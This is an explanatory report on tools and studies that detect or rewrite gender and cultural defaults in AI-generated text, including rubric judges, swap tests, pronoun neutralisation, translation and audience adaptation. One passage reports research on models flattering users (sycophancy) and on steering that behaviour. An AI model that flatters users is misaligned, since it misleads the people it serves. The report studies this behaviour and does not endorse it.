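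A classifier can also pick up the prejudices of the people who labelled its training examples. Ghai proposes a way to detect them: give each person some items twice, far apart, with only the group changed. One pair is "Women are such hypocrites" and "Men are such hypocrites", which a consistent person would rate as equally toxic. The person's score is the average difference over n pairs:

labeller bias = (1 / n) × Σ |rating of original − rating of swapped version|

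A score of zero means the person gave both versions of every pair the same rating. This could matter for default assumptions, because a labeller may notice an unexplained "she" for an engineer but overlook an unexplained "he". Ghai had not yet tested the idea.

### A language model with a rubric

A language model receives the user's request, the answer and a rubric (written instructions for judging the answer), and returns a verdict. Unlike a word list, this method can take the request into account.

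WildSEEK, the test of answers to real questions by Ceron and colleagues, includes a rubric for answers that default to the United States. It has three steps:

1. Look for a country in the question. The name of a US state, a US tax form or Medicare points to the United States, and "NHS" points to Britain. If there is no such clue, treat the country as unknown.
2. Look for signs of an American default in the answer. These include a US agency cited as the main authority, a dollar amount presented as a general rule, and American employment law presented as if it applied everywhere.
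3. Fail the answer if the country is unknown and the answer contains such signs without a clear warning. Pass it if it labels the information as American, tells the user to check local rules, or covers something universal, such as mathematics. An answer also passes if the question points to another country and the answer correctly applies that country's rules.

One of the paper's examples of US bias is an answer to "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The question names no country, but the answer lists the US tax authority, other US agencies and the US government's jobs website.

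Ceron and colleagues wrote their rubric for factual answers, and it might not catch the problem in the engineer's story. The request gives no country, so the paragraph would go on to the second step. But $4,000 is the price of one pump rather than a general rule, and holidays aren't among the listed signs. A rubric for stories would need to include holidays, prices and place names, plus a separate question about gender. A model could then link the price and the holiday to the same assumption, which a word list can't do.

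The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.82 for US bias, measured on only 31 cases. The human labels behind those figures are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two annotators scored 0.28 for US bias, and 0.40 after discussing their differences. This was their lowest agreement on any criterion. On the others, they reached about 0.8 or higher after discussion. They may have disagreed partly because it's often unclear what counts as American. For example, one response in the paper gives advice on making money and mentions eBay and Facebook Marketplace, which people use in many countries.

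The rubric still showed large differences between models. On analytical questions, which need judgement or comparison rather than a single fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 9.5% of the time without web search and 20.6% with it. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 13.4% to 9.5%. The team tested only for significant reductions, so the "not significant" results for Claude and GPT-5.4 don't mean that the increases were due to chance.

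A judge may also share the defaults it is supposed to find. A model that treats dollars as the normal currency could easily overlook the $4,000 pump. The choice of judge can matter a great deal, as it did in Tan and colleagues' study of everyday customs.

### The swap test

An editor can run a swap test on a single text by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. If the engineer's "his notes" becomes "her notes", the text still fits the request and nothing else has to change, so the engineer's gender is an unsupported assumption. If the story moves to Norway, both the price and the holiday have to change, so both depend on the same assumption about where it is set. If the request were for a story about a monk, "she" would conflict with it, so "he" would be justified.

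Researchers also test models by swapping parts of a prompt. TreeTracer, the tool by Pelossi and colleagues that draws a model's continuations as a branching diagram, combines these swaps with repeated sampling. In one test, the researchers gave a small version of Apertus, an open model, the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". They used 15 women's names and 15 men's names and collected 15 continuations for each name, or 225 per gender.

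A job that appears only after women's names in these samples may still have some probability after men's names. TreeTracer therefore calculates the probability of the same word after both sets of names:

female share = average probability after women's names / (average after women's names + average after men's names)

A share of 50% means the names made no difference. The share was 48.7% for "lawyer", 40.7% for "doctor" and 60.2% for "teacher". It was only 31.4% for "professional", which led to continuations such as "soccer player".

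This measure doesn't account for how common a word is. If a job has a probability of 70% after women's names and 10% after men's, the female share is 87.5%. It is also 87.5% if the probabilities are 0.7% and 0.1%, although hardly any user would see that job. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities, which users of a chatbot normally can't see.

Swapping names shows which jobs a model associates with women and men, but not which gender it assumes for an engineer. To test that, a researcher could swap the job instead and compare how often "he" follows "engineer" and "nurse". This would still miss a default that applies to both jobs, since a model that made every worker a man would show no difference between them.

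### Repeated sampling

Menz and colleagues used repeated sampling for their surgeon stories, and a researcher could test a model's engineers in the same way. A simple calculation shows how much more ten stories reveal than one. Suppose one model makes engineers male 50% of the time and another does so 90% of the time. A single male engineer is only 1.8 times as likely to come from the second model (0.9 / 0.5). If all ten engineers in ten stories are men, the second model is a far more likely source:

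(0.9 / 0.5)^10 ≈ 357 times as likely

With more stories, the researcher can also estimate the size of the lean. If 80 of 100 engineers are men, the margin of error is about eight percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.08

If a model writes 100 stories and 80% of the characters are men, whether that is too many depends on the standard the researcher applies. The same stories would also show how often the model sets them in the United States.

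Repeated sampling is little help in judging a particular text. Even if the model wrote equal numbers of male and female engineers, "his" in the sample paragraph would still have no basis in the request. The method also requires the original prompt, the model and its settings, which an editor who receives only the finished paragraph doesn't have.

A long manuscript can contain enough characters to show a pattern without repeated sampling. Ghai describes a prototype, DramatVis Personae, that finds the characters in a story and lets the writer label them by gender, race or any other category. It shows how often each group appears and which adjectives describe each character. In a version of *Sleeping Beauty*, the prince had more mentions than the princess, who is the title character. Such counts can reveal an imbalance, but not whether it came from the model, the prompts or the writer.

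### What AssumptionMiner's method offers for prose

Programmers face a similar problem when a model fills the gaps in a request for code. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, describes a tool that lists a model's unstated choices so that the programmer can revise them. A choice counts as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

- The request doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
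- A different choice would also satisfy the request, but would make the code behave differently.

For example, Wu describes a request for a program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The request didn't specify whether to return the numbers or their positions, how many pairs might work, or what to return if none did. GPT-4o's solution returned the positions, assumed that only one pair would work, and returned an empty list if there was none.

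AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the finished code, and prompts the model to list every decision the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The model then records each decision with a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity rating. The tool links each record to the lines of code the decision affects. If the programmer chooses an alternative, the tool rewrites only those lines.

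Wu tested the method on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. The score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A combination of two open models scored 0.816 when a match only had to be in the right category, such as error handling, and 0.66 when the description also had to match the actual decision. These figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, because that model wrote the reference list of assumptions and people checked only 109 of them.

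The method missed some assumptions and reported others that the code did not make. In one example, it missed that a program kept its users' details only in memory, because no word in the code pointed to it. In another, it reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the code contained no such rule. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In an early test on 30 tasks, asking a model to list its assumptions scored 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the two-step prompt that first asks for decisions and alternatives.

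Wu's definition applies to prose with little change. A record for the sample paragraph could describe the engineer as a man, give "a woman" and "no stated gender" as alternatives, and link to the words "his" and "he". Users could then change the assumption, or ignore it if the engineer's gender didn't matter to them.

The third condition is harder to apply to a story. Two programs differ if they produce different results from the same input, but no similar test shows whether an engineer's gender matters. Stories also contain far more unrequested choices, since the user didn't ask for notes, a bolt or a deadline either. A version for prose would therefore need a short list of categories to check, such as gender, country and religion.

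Revisions can also cause new problems. AssumptionMiner changed less of each program than the other methods did, but 17% of its revised programs would not compile, compared with none for the other methods, mainly because changing one choice broke code that depended on another. In prose, replacing Thanksgiving with a Norwegian holiday would similarly leave the pump priced in dollars, but no compiler would flag the mismatch.

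There is some evidence that models can list their assumptions in tasks other than programming. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For each of 90 prompts, a model ranked ten descriptions by probability, and people chose the best of those ranked first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

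A plausible list doesn't prove that the listed assumptions shaped the answer. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that they did. They found patterns in the models' internal numbers that matched the stated assumptions, and strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how much the models flattered users. The changes were mostly in the expected direction, but the assumption that the user wanted objectivity had the opposite effect. The study tested assumptions about users' aims, such as reassurance or information, so it is still unknown whether the approach works as well for a character's gender or a story's country.

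### Products, prototypes and proposals

The products that writers can use today mostly check wording. The tools that can test a model are research projects.

| Tool | Method | What it checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| retext-equality and alex | Word list | Insensitive wording in English | Open-source software |
| Microsoft Word | Behaved like a word list in the University of Illinois test | Several kinds of bias, including gender and culture | Product; checks are off by default |
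| Witty | Highlights words and suggests alternatives | Wording in English, German and French | Product; browser extension last updated in January 2025 |
| Textio | Suggests changes to individual words | Job advertisements | Product, as of 2023 |
| Inclusify, later Diversifix | Word database and grammar software | Generic masculine in German | Prototype with a public website, as of 2022 |
| FairText | Word list, classifier and coreference resolution | Gendered wording in English | Basic prototype, as of 2023 |
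| DramatVis Personae | Counts and describes characters | Stories in English | Research prototype |
| WildSEEK | Language model with a rubric | Chatbot answers, including US-centred ones | Research test |
| TreeTracer | Swap test and repeated sampling | Language models | Research tool |
| AssumptionMiner | Language model that lists choices | Code | Research tool |

Ghai's test for labellers is still a proposal, as is any version of AssumptionMiner for prose.

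According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Word 'Woke' Settings Explained*, Word 2016 introduced a setting for gender-specific language, and Microsoft added more settings in early 2020. Ithaca College's *How to Use the Inclusive Language Check in Microsoft Office* lists nine checks, including cultural bias, ethnic slurs and gender-neutral pronouns. Google announced similar suggestions for Google Docs in 2021. Checks for biased or offensive wording would probably not flag a mention of Thanksgiving or a price in dollars, since neither is offensive.

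Witty Works advertises its tool Witty as a way to monitor the output of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, with statistics on the biased wording it finds. These statistics could show that certain words appear often in an organisation's AI-written texts. But employees sometimes ask for a man or an American setting in their prompts, so the totals couldn't separate the model's defaults from the users' requests.

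### Why most flags can be false alarms

A tool can detect most real cases and still be wrong more often than right when it raises a flag. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 sentences contain an unsupported assumption. A tool finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences:

correct flags = 0.90 × 40 = 36

false alarms = 0.05 × 960 = 48

Only 36 of the tool's 84 flags (43%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because sentences without a problem are 24 times as common as sentences with one.

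The same tool looks much better on a text with more real cases.

| Real cases in 1,000 sentences | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Test results can make a tool look more precise than it will be in ordinary use. Every task in the AssumptionMiner test contained at least two implicit assumptions. For the Inclusify test, Pomerenke took web texts that already used inclusive German and created versions with the generic masculine. Ordinary documents may contain fewer of the problems a tool looks for than either test did, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

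A second check can remove many false alarms. For example, a word list could pick out the 84 sentences, and a language model could then compare each one with the request. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep about 32 of the 36 correct flags and 2 of the 48 false alarms. About 93% of the remaining flags would be right, but the two checks would miss 8 of the 40 real cases instead of 4. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both checks are likely to get some of the same sentences wrong.

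The calculation also assumes that people agree on which 40 sentences are real cases. They could often agree about gender in a short story, because the request either specifies it or doesn't. The low agreement between WildSEEK's annotators suggests that agreeing about American defaults is much harder.

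## How tools rewrite text for different readers

Since 2021, software has been able to change "he" to "they" in simple English sentences with very few mistakes. Adapting a text's holidays, food and jokes for readers in another country is much harder, because each replacement has to suit the readers and fit the rest of the story.

### From "he" to "they"

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, illustrate the task with the sentence "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up." A careful editor would make it neutral in four steps:

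1. Find whom the pronouns refer to. "His" and "he" refer to the same child.
2. Check whether the child's gender is known. If the user asked for a story about a boy, "he" is correct and should stay.
3. Change the gendered words. "His" becomes "their", "he" becomes "they" and "fireman" becomes "firefighter".
4. Repair the verb. "Grows" becomes "grow" because its subject is now "they", but "is" stays because its subject is "dream".

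The result is "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up."

A program that only finds and replaces words makes mistakes. "Her" has to become "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". "He's" can mean "he is" or "he has", and Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) report in *NeuTral Rewriter* that their first program turned "He's worked" into "They are worked". To correct verbs, a program also has to identify which ones have "he" or "she" as their subject.

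Sun and colleagues therefore combined a word list with software that links each verb to its subject. For words such as "her", their program wrote out both versions of the sentence and kept the one to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They ran the program on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and used the resulting pairs to train a neural model that rewrites a sentence in one step. They then tested both on 500 sentences from sources such as news articles, jokes and Twitter:

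word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct version

Leaving the sentences unchanged gave an error rate of 12.4%, so about one word in eight had to change. The program reduced the rate to 0.63% and the neural model to 0.99%. Both made more mistakes in sentences about women, partly because the program sometimes chose the wrong replacement for "her". Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a similar model on 2.3 million Reddit sentences, and it had an error rate of 0.18% or lower on three test sets.

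These low error rates are for changing pronouns and repairing verbs. Neither system checks whether the person's gender is known, so both would remove "he" from a story about a boy. Sun and colleagues left out sentences about more than one person, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues' system can't change one person's pronouns while leaving another's alone. It would turn "The engineer told Maria that he had finished, and she thanked him" into "The engineer told Maria that they had finished, and they thanked them", so readers can no longer tell who thanked whom.

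A chatbot that has the user's request can take all four steps, but it may add a new assumption as it rewrites. Models did this in the *ProText* tests, and they also got people's gender wrong by assuming that couples were heterosexual. A second check of the rewritten text would catch some of these errors.

Making a sentence neutral can also change what it claims. Bedge, Danelian and Smith, in *Identifying and Neutralizing Gender Bias from Text*, trained two models on social-media posts they had corrected by hand. One correction turns "He who hesitates is lost" into "Those who hesitate are lost", which keeps the meaning and avoids a singular "they". Another turns "Only a woman can nurture children properly" into "Anyone can nurture children properly", which contradicts the writer's belief. The original is a sexist opinion rather than an unsupported assumption, so a tool that looks for assumptions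 should leave it alone.

Overall scores can hide this kind of loss. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a competition in which a language model, with spot checks by human experts, scored each rewriting system on removing gender assumptions, neutral wording, and quality, which included keeping the meaning. The overall score was the average of the three, so a system that scored 100% on the first two and 40% on quality would still get 80%.

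### Why gendered languages need more changes

The English sentence "We are looking for a talented professor who is a master of his field" needs only one change to become gender-neutral, from "his" to "their". Pomerenke gives the German version, *Wir suchen einen talentierten Professor, der Meister seines Faches ist*. Six of its ten words depend on the professor's gender: the article, the adjective, both nouns, the relative pronoun and the word for "his".

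German writers can use both the feminine and masculine forms, look for a neutral word, or merge the two forms with a special character, as in *Kanzler:in* for a chancellor of any gender. Merging the forms of all six words in the sentence about the professor would make it almost unreadable. Plural nouns are easier, because German uses the same article for women and men in the plural.

Official style guides disagree about these options, so a tool can't apply one rule everywhere. In 2021, Germany's federal institute for materials research recommended a star inside the word, the family ministry advised against special characters, and Bavaria's digital ministry used a dot. This disagreement may be one reason suggesting a replacement is harder than finding the problem. Pomerenke's tool Inclusify found most of the masculine forms it searched for, but its top five suggestions included the wording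 used in the real text in only 44% of cases.

Training examples are also scarce, since few texts exist in both a masculine and an inclusive version. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023) solves this by using translation software's tendency to default to masculine forms. The researchers machine-translated inclusive German text into another language and back, which produced masculine versions of it. They then trained a model to turn the masculine versions back into the inclusive ones. In a survey of 294 people who might benefit from inclusive language, participants found the model's output fairer than the unaltered masculine text, although that comparison is a weak test.

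Newer systems use the inclusive wording available in each language. *GeNRe* (2025) rewrites French with collective nouns. For example, *les policiers* ("the police officers") could become *la police*, and the verb would have to change from plural to singular. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) trains models on examples of inclusive Polish.

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, argue that a translation should keep a person's gender open whenever the source does. Results from Italian show that models can fall far short of this. A public challenge, *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), gave models three separate tasks: finding gendered expressions, rewriting them, and translating from English without adding a gender. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*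 (2025) reports the results for four open models.

In one test of translation into Italian, the models could use new word endings such as the schwa (ə), and 46% of the translations that the researchers read were fully inclusive. In another test, which called for conventional Italian, only 6% were inclusive and 82% were gendered. New endings are probably easier because the model can change one word at a time, whereas conventional neutral wording often requires rewriting the whole sentence. Half of the inclusive translations in conventional Italian used the word *persona* ("person"), which would soon become repetitive in a longer text.

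### Offering both forms

Translation software can show both a feminine and a masculine translation instead of looking for neutral wording. Google introduced this in 2018. Someone who typed the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* then got both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

The first version of the feature checked whether the source sentence was neutral, then translated it separately for each gender. The two translations often differed in other ways too, and for up to 40% of suitable sentences the software failed to show both. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, describes a method that avoids this:

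1. Translate the sentence once.
2. Check whether a neutral source has led to a gendered translation.
3. If so, rewrite the translation for the other gender.
4. Show both versions only if gender is the sole difference between them.

When the new system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google also measured how much less often the software chose a gender that the source had left open:

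bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

For Turkish, the new method raised the reduction from 60% to 95%. If the original software had chosen a gender in 90% of cases, for example, a 95% reduction would lower that to 4.5%.

According to a June 2026 copy of Google's help page, the feature offers both forms of single words in several languages, but both forms of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The page states that the two versions appear in alphabetical order by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine" regardless of the job.

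Two versions are enough only when a sentence mentions one person of unknown gender. A Spanish translation of "The nurse told the doctor that the engineer had arrived" could need eight versions, because each of the three people could be a woman or a man (2 × 2 × 2). Offering two forms also leaves out non-binary people, and Sun and colleagues suggest adding a neutral translation.

### Asking the user

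Fairslator, a plug-in by the language technologist Michal Měchura, works with DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. It checks their translations for choices that the source text doesn't settle, such as a person's gender. When it finds one, it asks the user a question such as "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?" and changes the word forms to match the answer.

Měchura objects that labels such as "masculine" and "feminine" don't help people who can't read the target language. When they translate a sentence about a doctor, they can't tell whether the label applies to the doctor, the person they are addressing or themselves. A question that repeats the word "doctor" avoids this confusion.

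*A Taxonomy of Bias-Causing Ambiguities in Machine Translation* (Měchura, 2022) covers ambiguities of number and formality as well as gender. The English "you" can mean one person or several, and many languages have both a casual and a polite word for it. Fairslator also prompts users to choose between these options.

According to Fairslator's website, no AI, "however smart", can guess a person's gender if the input contains no clues. This argument is strong when the input is a single sentence. In a longer document, a doctor's name or pronoun may appear a page after the first mention, so a system that reads the whole document would need to ask the user less often. Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either, for instance when translating a letter signed "Dr Smith", so the software needs a neutral option.

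Asking is also technically difficult. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* points out that the software has to recognise that the source text doesn't contain the answer, then produce a correct translation for each possible answer.

### One passage for two audiences

Audience adaptation means rewriting a text so that its references and assumptions fit a named group of readers. An editor or a model first looks for culture-specific items, such as holidays, foods, brands, units and idioms. It then decides whether these readers will understand each one, and keeps, explains or replaces it. The following passage, invented for illustration, is for American readers:

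> It was 20 degrees on the day before Thanksgiving, and the farm's water pump had frozen. The engineer drove 30 miles to Home Depot, paid $60 for a heater and had the water running before the guests arrived with their pies.

For British readers, the story can stay in the United States:

> It was minus 7 on the day before Thanksgiving, the American harvest holiday, and the farm's water pump had frozen. The engineer drove 30 miles to a DIY shop, paid $60 for a heater and had the water running before the guests arrived with their pumpkin pies.

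For readers in Norway, an editor could move the whole story there:

> It was minus 7 on the day before Christmas Eve, and the farm's water pump had frozen. The engineer drove 50 kilometres to a hardware shop, paid 600 kroner for a heater and had the water running before the guests arrived with their Christmas biscuits.

| Item | British readers, story stays in the US | Norwegian readers, story moves to Norway |
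|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | Converted to Celsius | Converted to Celsius |
| Thanksgiving | Kept and explained | Replaced with a local holiday |
| 30 miles | Kept | Converted to kilometres |
| Home Depot | Replaced with a general term | Replaced with a general term |
| $60 | Kept | Replaced with a local price |
| Pies | Made more specific | Replaced with a local food |

The easiest item to miss is "20 degrees", which looks neutral but assumes Fahrenheit. A British reader would take it as Celsius, which is mild, and not understand why the pump froze.

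Moving the story works only because Norway also has cold winters and a holiday that brings families together. In Singapore the pump wouldn't freeze, so the story would need a new plot. The Norwegian version adds a Christian festival, and its readers learn nothing about Thanksgiving.

### *Friends* for Indian viewers

In an early test of this kind of adaptation, *Translating Across Cultures* (Singh, Patidar and Vig, 2024) had three Llama models adapt 1,110 conversations from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience. The dialogue stayed in English, so the test separated cultural adaptation from translation.

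Three annotators from India first marked 3,192 references that might need to change, and discussed each one until they agreed. They judged how unfamiliar each reference was to Indian viewers, regardless of its origin. The analysis therefore left out items such as pizza, which is foreign in origin but common in India. Sushi counted as somewhat unfamiliar, and rodeos and Thanksgiving as largely unknown.

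The researchers measured how many of the marked references no longer appeared in the adapted version. Another language model, Mixtral, rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| References changed | 45.0% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Fit with Indian culture | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Naturalness | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Original meaning kept | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
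| Stereotypes (lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

Llama 2 changed the fewest references, and its versions read most naturally and kept the most meaning. The two Llama 3 models adapted the dialogue for India more thoroughly but lost more of the original. Llama 3 70B did better than the smaller Llama 3 8B on every rating while changing slightly fewer references, so the quality of the changes matters as well as their number.

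Some replacements were Indian but made no sense in context. In one scene, two characters discuss breaking something valuable that belongs to a woman, and Monica suggests her leg. Llama 2 changed "leg" to "bindi", a mark worn on the forehead, which can't be broken. In another scene, Monica asks a man whether he wants to spell something out with noodles. Two models changed the noodles to naan, a flatbread, and the third changed them to gulab jamun, a round sweet.

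Mixtral nevertheless rated more than 99% of the individual changes as correct. Singh and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between its ratings of whole conversations and people's ratings, but they didn't compare its ratings of individual changes with people's.

### Translating novels

Translators also have to choose between staying close to the author's words and writing what sounds natural to the reader. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this choice by having models translate sentences from novels such as *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby* in 12 directions between five languages.

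Without special instructions, most models stayed close to the original. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write for the reader, its naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94 out of 7, but its fidelity score fell from 5.10 to 4.94. DeepSeek V3.2 lost fidelity under the same instruction and didn't become more natural.

No single instruction suits every cultural reference. In one of the paper's Chinese examples, a woman plays a *pipa*, a kind of lute. The better translation keeps the word, while the worse one changes it to "banjo". In another example, the better translation replaces "speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", a saying that names a historical figure, with "speak of the devil".

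The models did best with geography and nature, and worst with items such as idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from the individual words. Models translated an item better when they had picked its correct version in a multiple-choice question, but even then some of their translations scored poorly.

The scores came from GPT-5-nano, which agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. But the comparison with the model left out cases where the two annotators differed by more than two points, which probably makes the model look more reliable than it is.

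### One story with different details

A model can replace every detail correctly and still produce the same story for readers everywhere. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues call this templated localization in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026). In their example, Mark visits a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice, notices he has received too much change, and goes back to return it. Biren does the same at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket practice.

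They contrast this with a story whose plot also belongs to its setting. In that version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai and is almost home after a slow trip through traffic when he finds a passenger's bag and goes back to return it.

To see which kind models write, the researchers asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities. They collected 120,625 stories per model and trained a classifier to recognise the nationality from the text. They then hid the words most closely linked to each nationality until the classifier did no better than chance. They had to hide 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models.

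If the stories share a template, hiding the local words should make them more alike. The researchers checked this by comparing sequences of four words:

similarity = sequences that appear in both stories / sequences that appear in either story

For GPT-4o mini, the average similarity between stories for different nationalities rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of random words resulted in a similarity below 2.1%, so the result points to shared wording. For example, the opening "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities.

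Stories with a similarity of 2.1% still have very few phrases in common. The figure is good evidence of stock phrases but weak evidence that whole stories are copies with different names. The measure would also miss the same plot told in different words. Rettberg and Wigers, who read such stories for their plots, found that stories about many nationalities shared a return to a small town, which is more direct evidence of a template.

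Bhatt and colleagues also compared the local words with a list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For GPT-4o mini, 61 countries had at least one match, and in 19 of them the matches were offensive on average. Most of the 19 are in the Global South, particularly Africa and West Asia. Some of the averages probably rest on only a few words, because even Australia, which had the highest share of matches, had fewer than 2% of its local words match a stereotype.

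Bhatt and colleagues accept rewrites that keep the plot and change the details when the aim is to preserve the content, as when a teacher wants the same arithmetic problem with a familiar currency and snack. Changing the details of an existing story is a poor way to write a new one about life in another country.

### What people in India noticed

Mistakes in local details are hard to notice for anyone who doesn't know the place. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore had people in India read stories about their own regions. They began with focus groups and surveys of 24 people, whose comments fell into seven types.

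| Type of problem | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a piece of jewellery that is only for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" |
| Oversimplification | A family eats "Kolkata fish curry" rather than a dish with a name |
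| Factual error | A character visits a market in Guntur that doesn't exist |
| Language error | A word for an uncle by marriage refers to an aunt |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages read 540 stories that six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators found at least one problem in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 problems per story, or about one for every five sentences.

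The 88% figure includes spelling, grammar and logic as well as culture, and only one person judged each story. English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each. The study had no stories by human writers for comparison, so it can't show whether a novelist from Delhi would describe a village in Kerala more accurately.

The number of problems was 56% higher in languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in English, and four times as high in languages with less training text, such as Marathi and Odia. Language errors accounted for much of the difference. Stories set in small towns and villages had about one more problem than those set in large cities.

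Counting only problems would reward vague stories, because a model can avoid problems by saying little about a culture. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story (3.5) but also the fewest cultural details (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 problems among 87 details, and readers found its stories the easiest to relate to.

Bhagat and colleagues also turned the annotators' comments into 1,683 questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. GPT-4.1 got 76% right on English questions based on mistakes in its own stories. As with the novels, the models often failed to use what they knew. But 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so some of the correct answers were guesses.

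### Who decides what an audience wants

Kawin Ethayarajh built an early tool, a website called Toasted, as a master's student at the University of Toronto. According to the university, it scored how well a text would appeal to groups such as women, men, college students and retirees, highlighted words that leaned towards one audience, and suggested alternatives. It rated an advertisement for Kylie Jenner's cosmetics as 57% better than average at appealing to women. Ethayarajh also hoped to define audiences by place, such as shoppers in Southern California.

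Toasted inferred these preferences from which words appear near each other. It treated "squad" as strongly male, for instance, because the word often appears near phrases such as "these guys". This shows how people have used the word, but not whether women dislike it. Bedge and colleagues labelled "Roll up to the party with the squad" as free of gender bias. A tool that replaces such words whenever the audience is female could also create a new stereotype of how to write for women.

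The person who writes a language model's instructions makes many of these decisions. In one *Friends* scene, a friend guesses that Monica has had sex. Llama 3 8B changed this to "You got married, didn't you?", which spoils the joke and alters the plot. The change fit the model's instructions, because Singh and colleagues had told it to adapt taboo subjects for India, and one of their sample adaptations replaced a kiss with a handshake. Some Indian viewers might prefer the milder version, but others may watch the show because it is American.

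Adaptation can also change who is in a story. Llama 3 70B turned a Jewish roommate who had left candles for Chanukah into a Hindu one with lamps for Diwali. Diwali is more familiar in India, but the change made a character from a small religious minority part of the majority. In the scene with Monica, Llama 3 8B also turned "Paul the Wine Guy" into "Rohan the IT guy", although the instructions for rating the adaptations list IT support work as a stereotype about Indians.

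Bhagat and colleagues propose that when a request leaves cultural details open, a model could ask a question, offer several versions or decline to answer. Asking works well if the user knows the audience. A Norwegian writer who wants a story for readers in Guntur can say whether to move the setting there, but may not notice that the market in the adapted story doesn't exist. Singh and colleagues see a model's adaptation as a starting point for human experts to refine, and an expert would need to know Guntur to catch an error like this.

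## What happens when people write with these models and tools

People who write with a model's help adopt some of its assumptions, often without noticing. In one experiment, autocomplete made Indian writers' essays more like Americans' essays. In another, word suggestions made the numbers of male and female doctors in people's stories nearly equal. There is less evidence on whether flags and rewrites help. The best evidence comes from job advertisements. Replacing masculine job titles in German adverts attracted more women, but changing the tone of English adverts made almost no difference.

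### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared 60 people in India with 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, while the rest wrote without suggestions.

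The researchers did not tell the model to favour any country. The first food it suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It could adapt once a writer typed something that pointed to India.

| Writers | Average time per text without AI | With AI | Time saved | Share of the text that came from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% | 53% |
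| American | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% | 42% |

The difference in time saved between Americans and Indians was not statistically significant. The paper still concludes that Americans benefited more, because it divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, and Indians accepted more. This measures benefit poorly, since a fast typist who accepted one useless suggestion would score well. The results support the narrower claim that Indian writers saved about as much time as Americans but used more of the model's words to do so.

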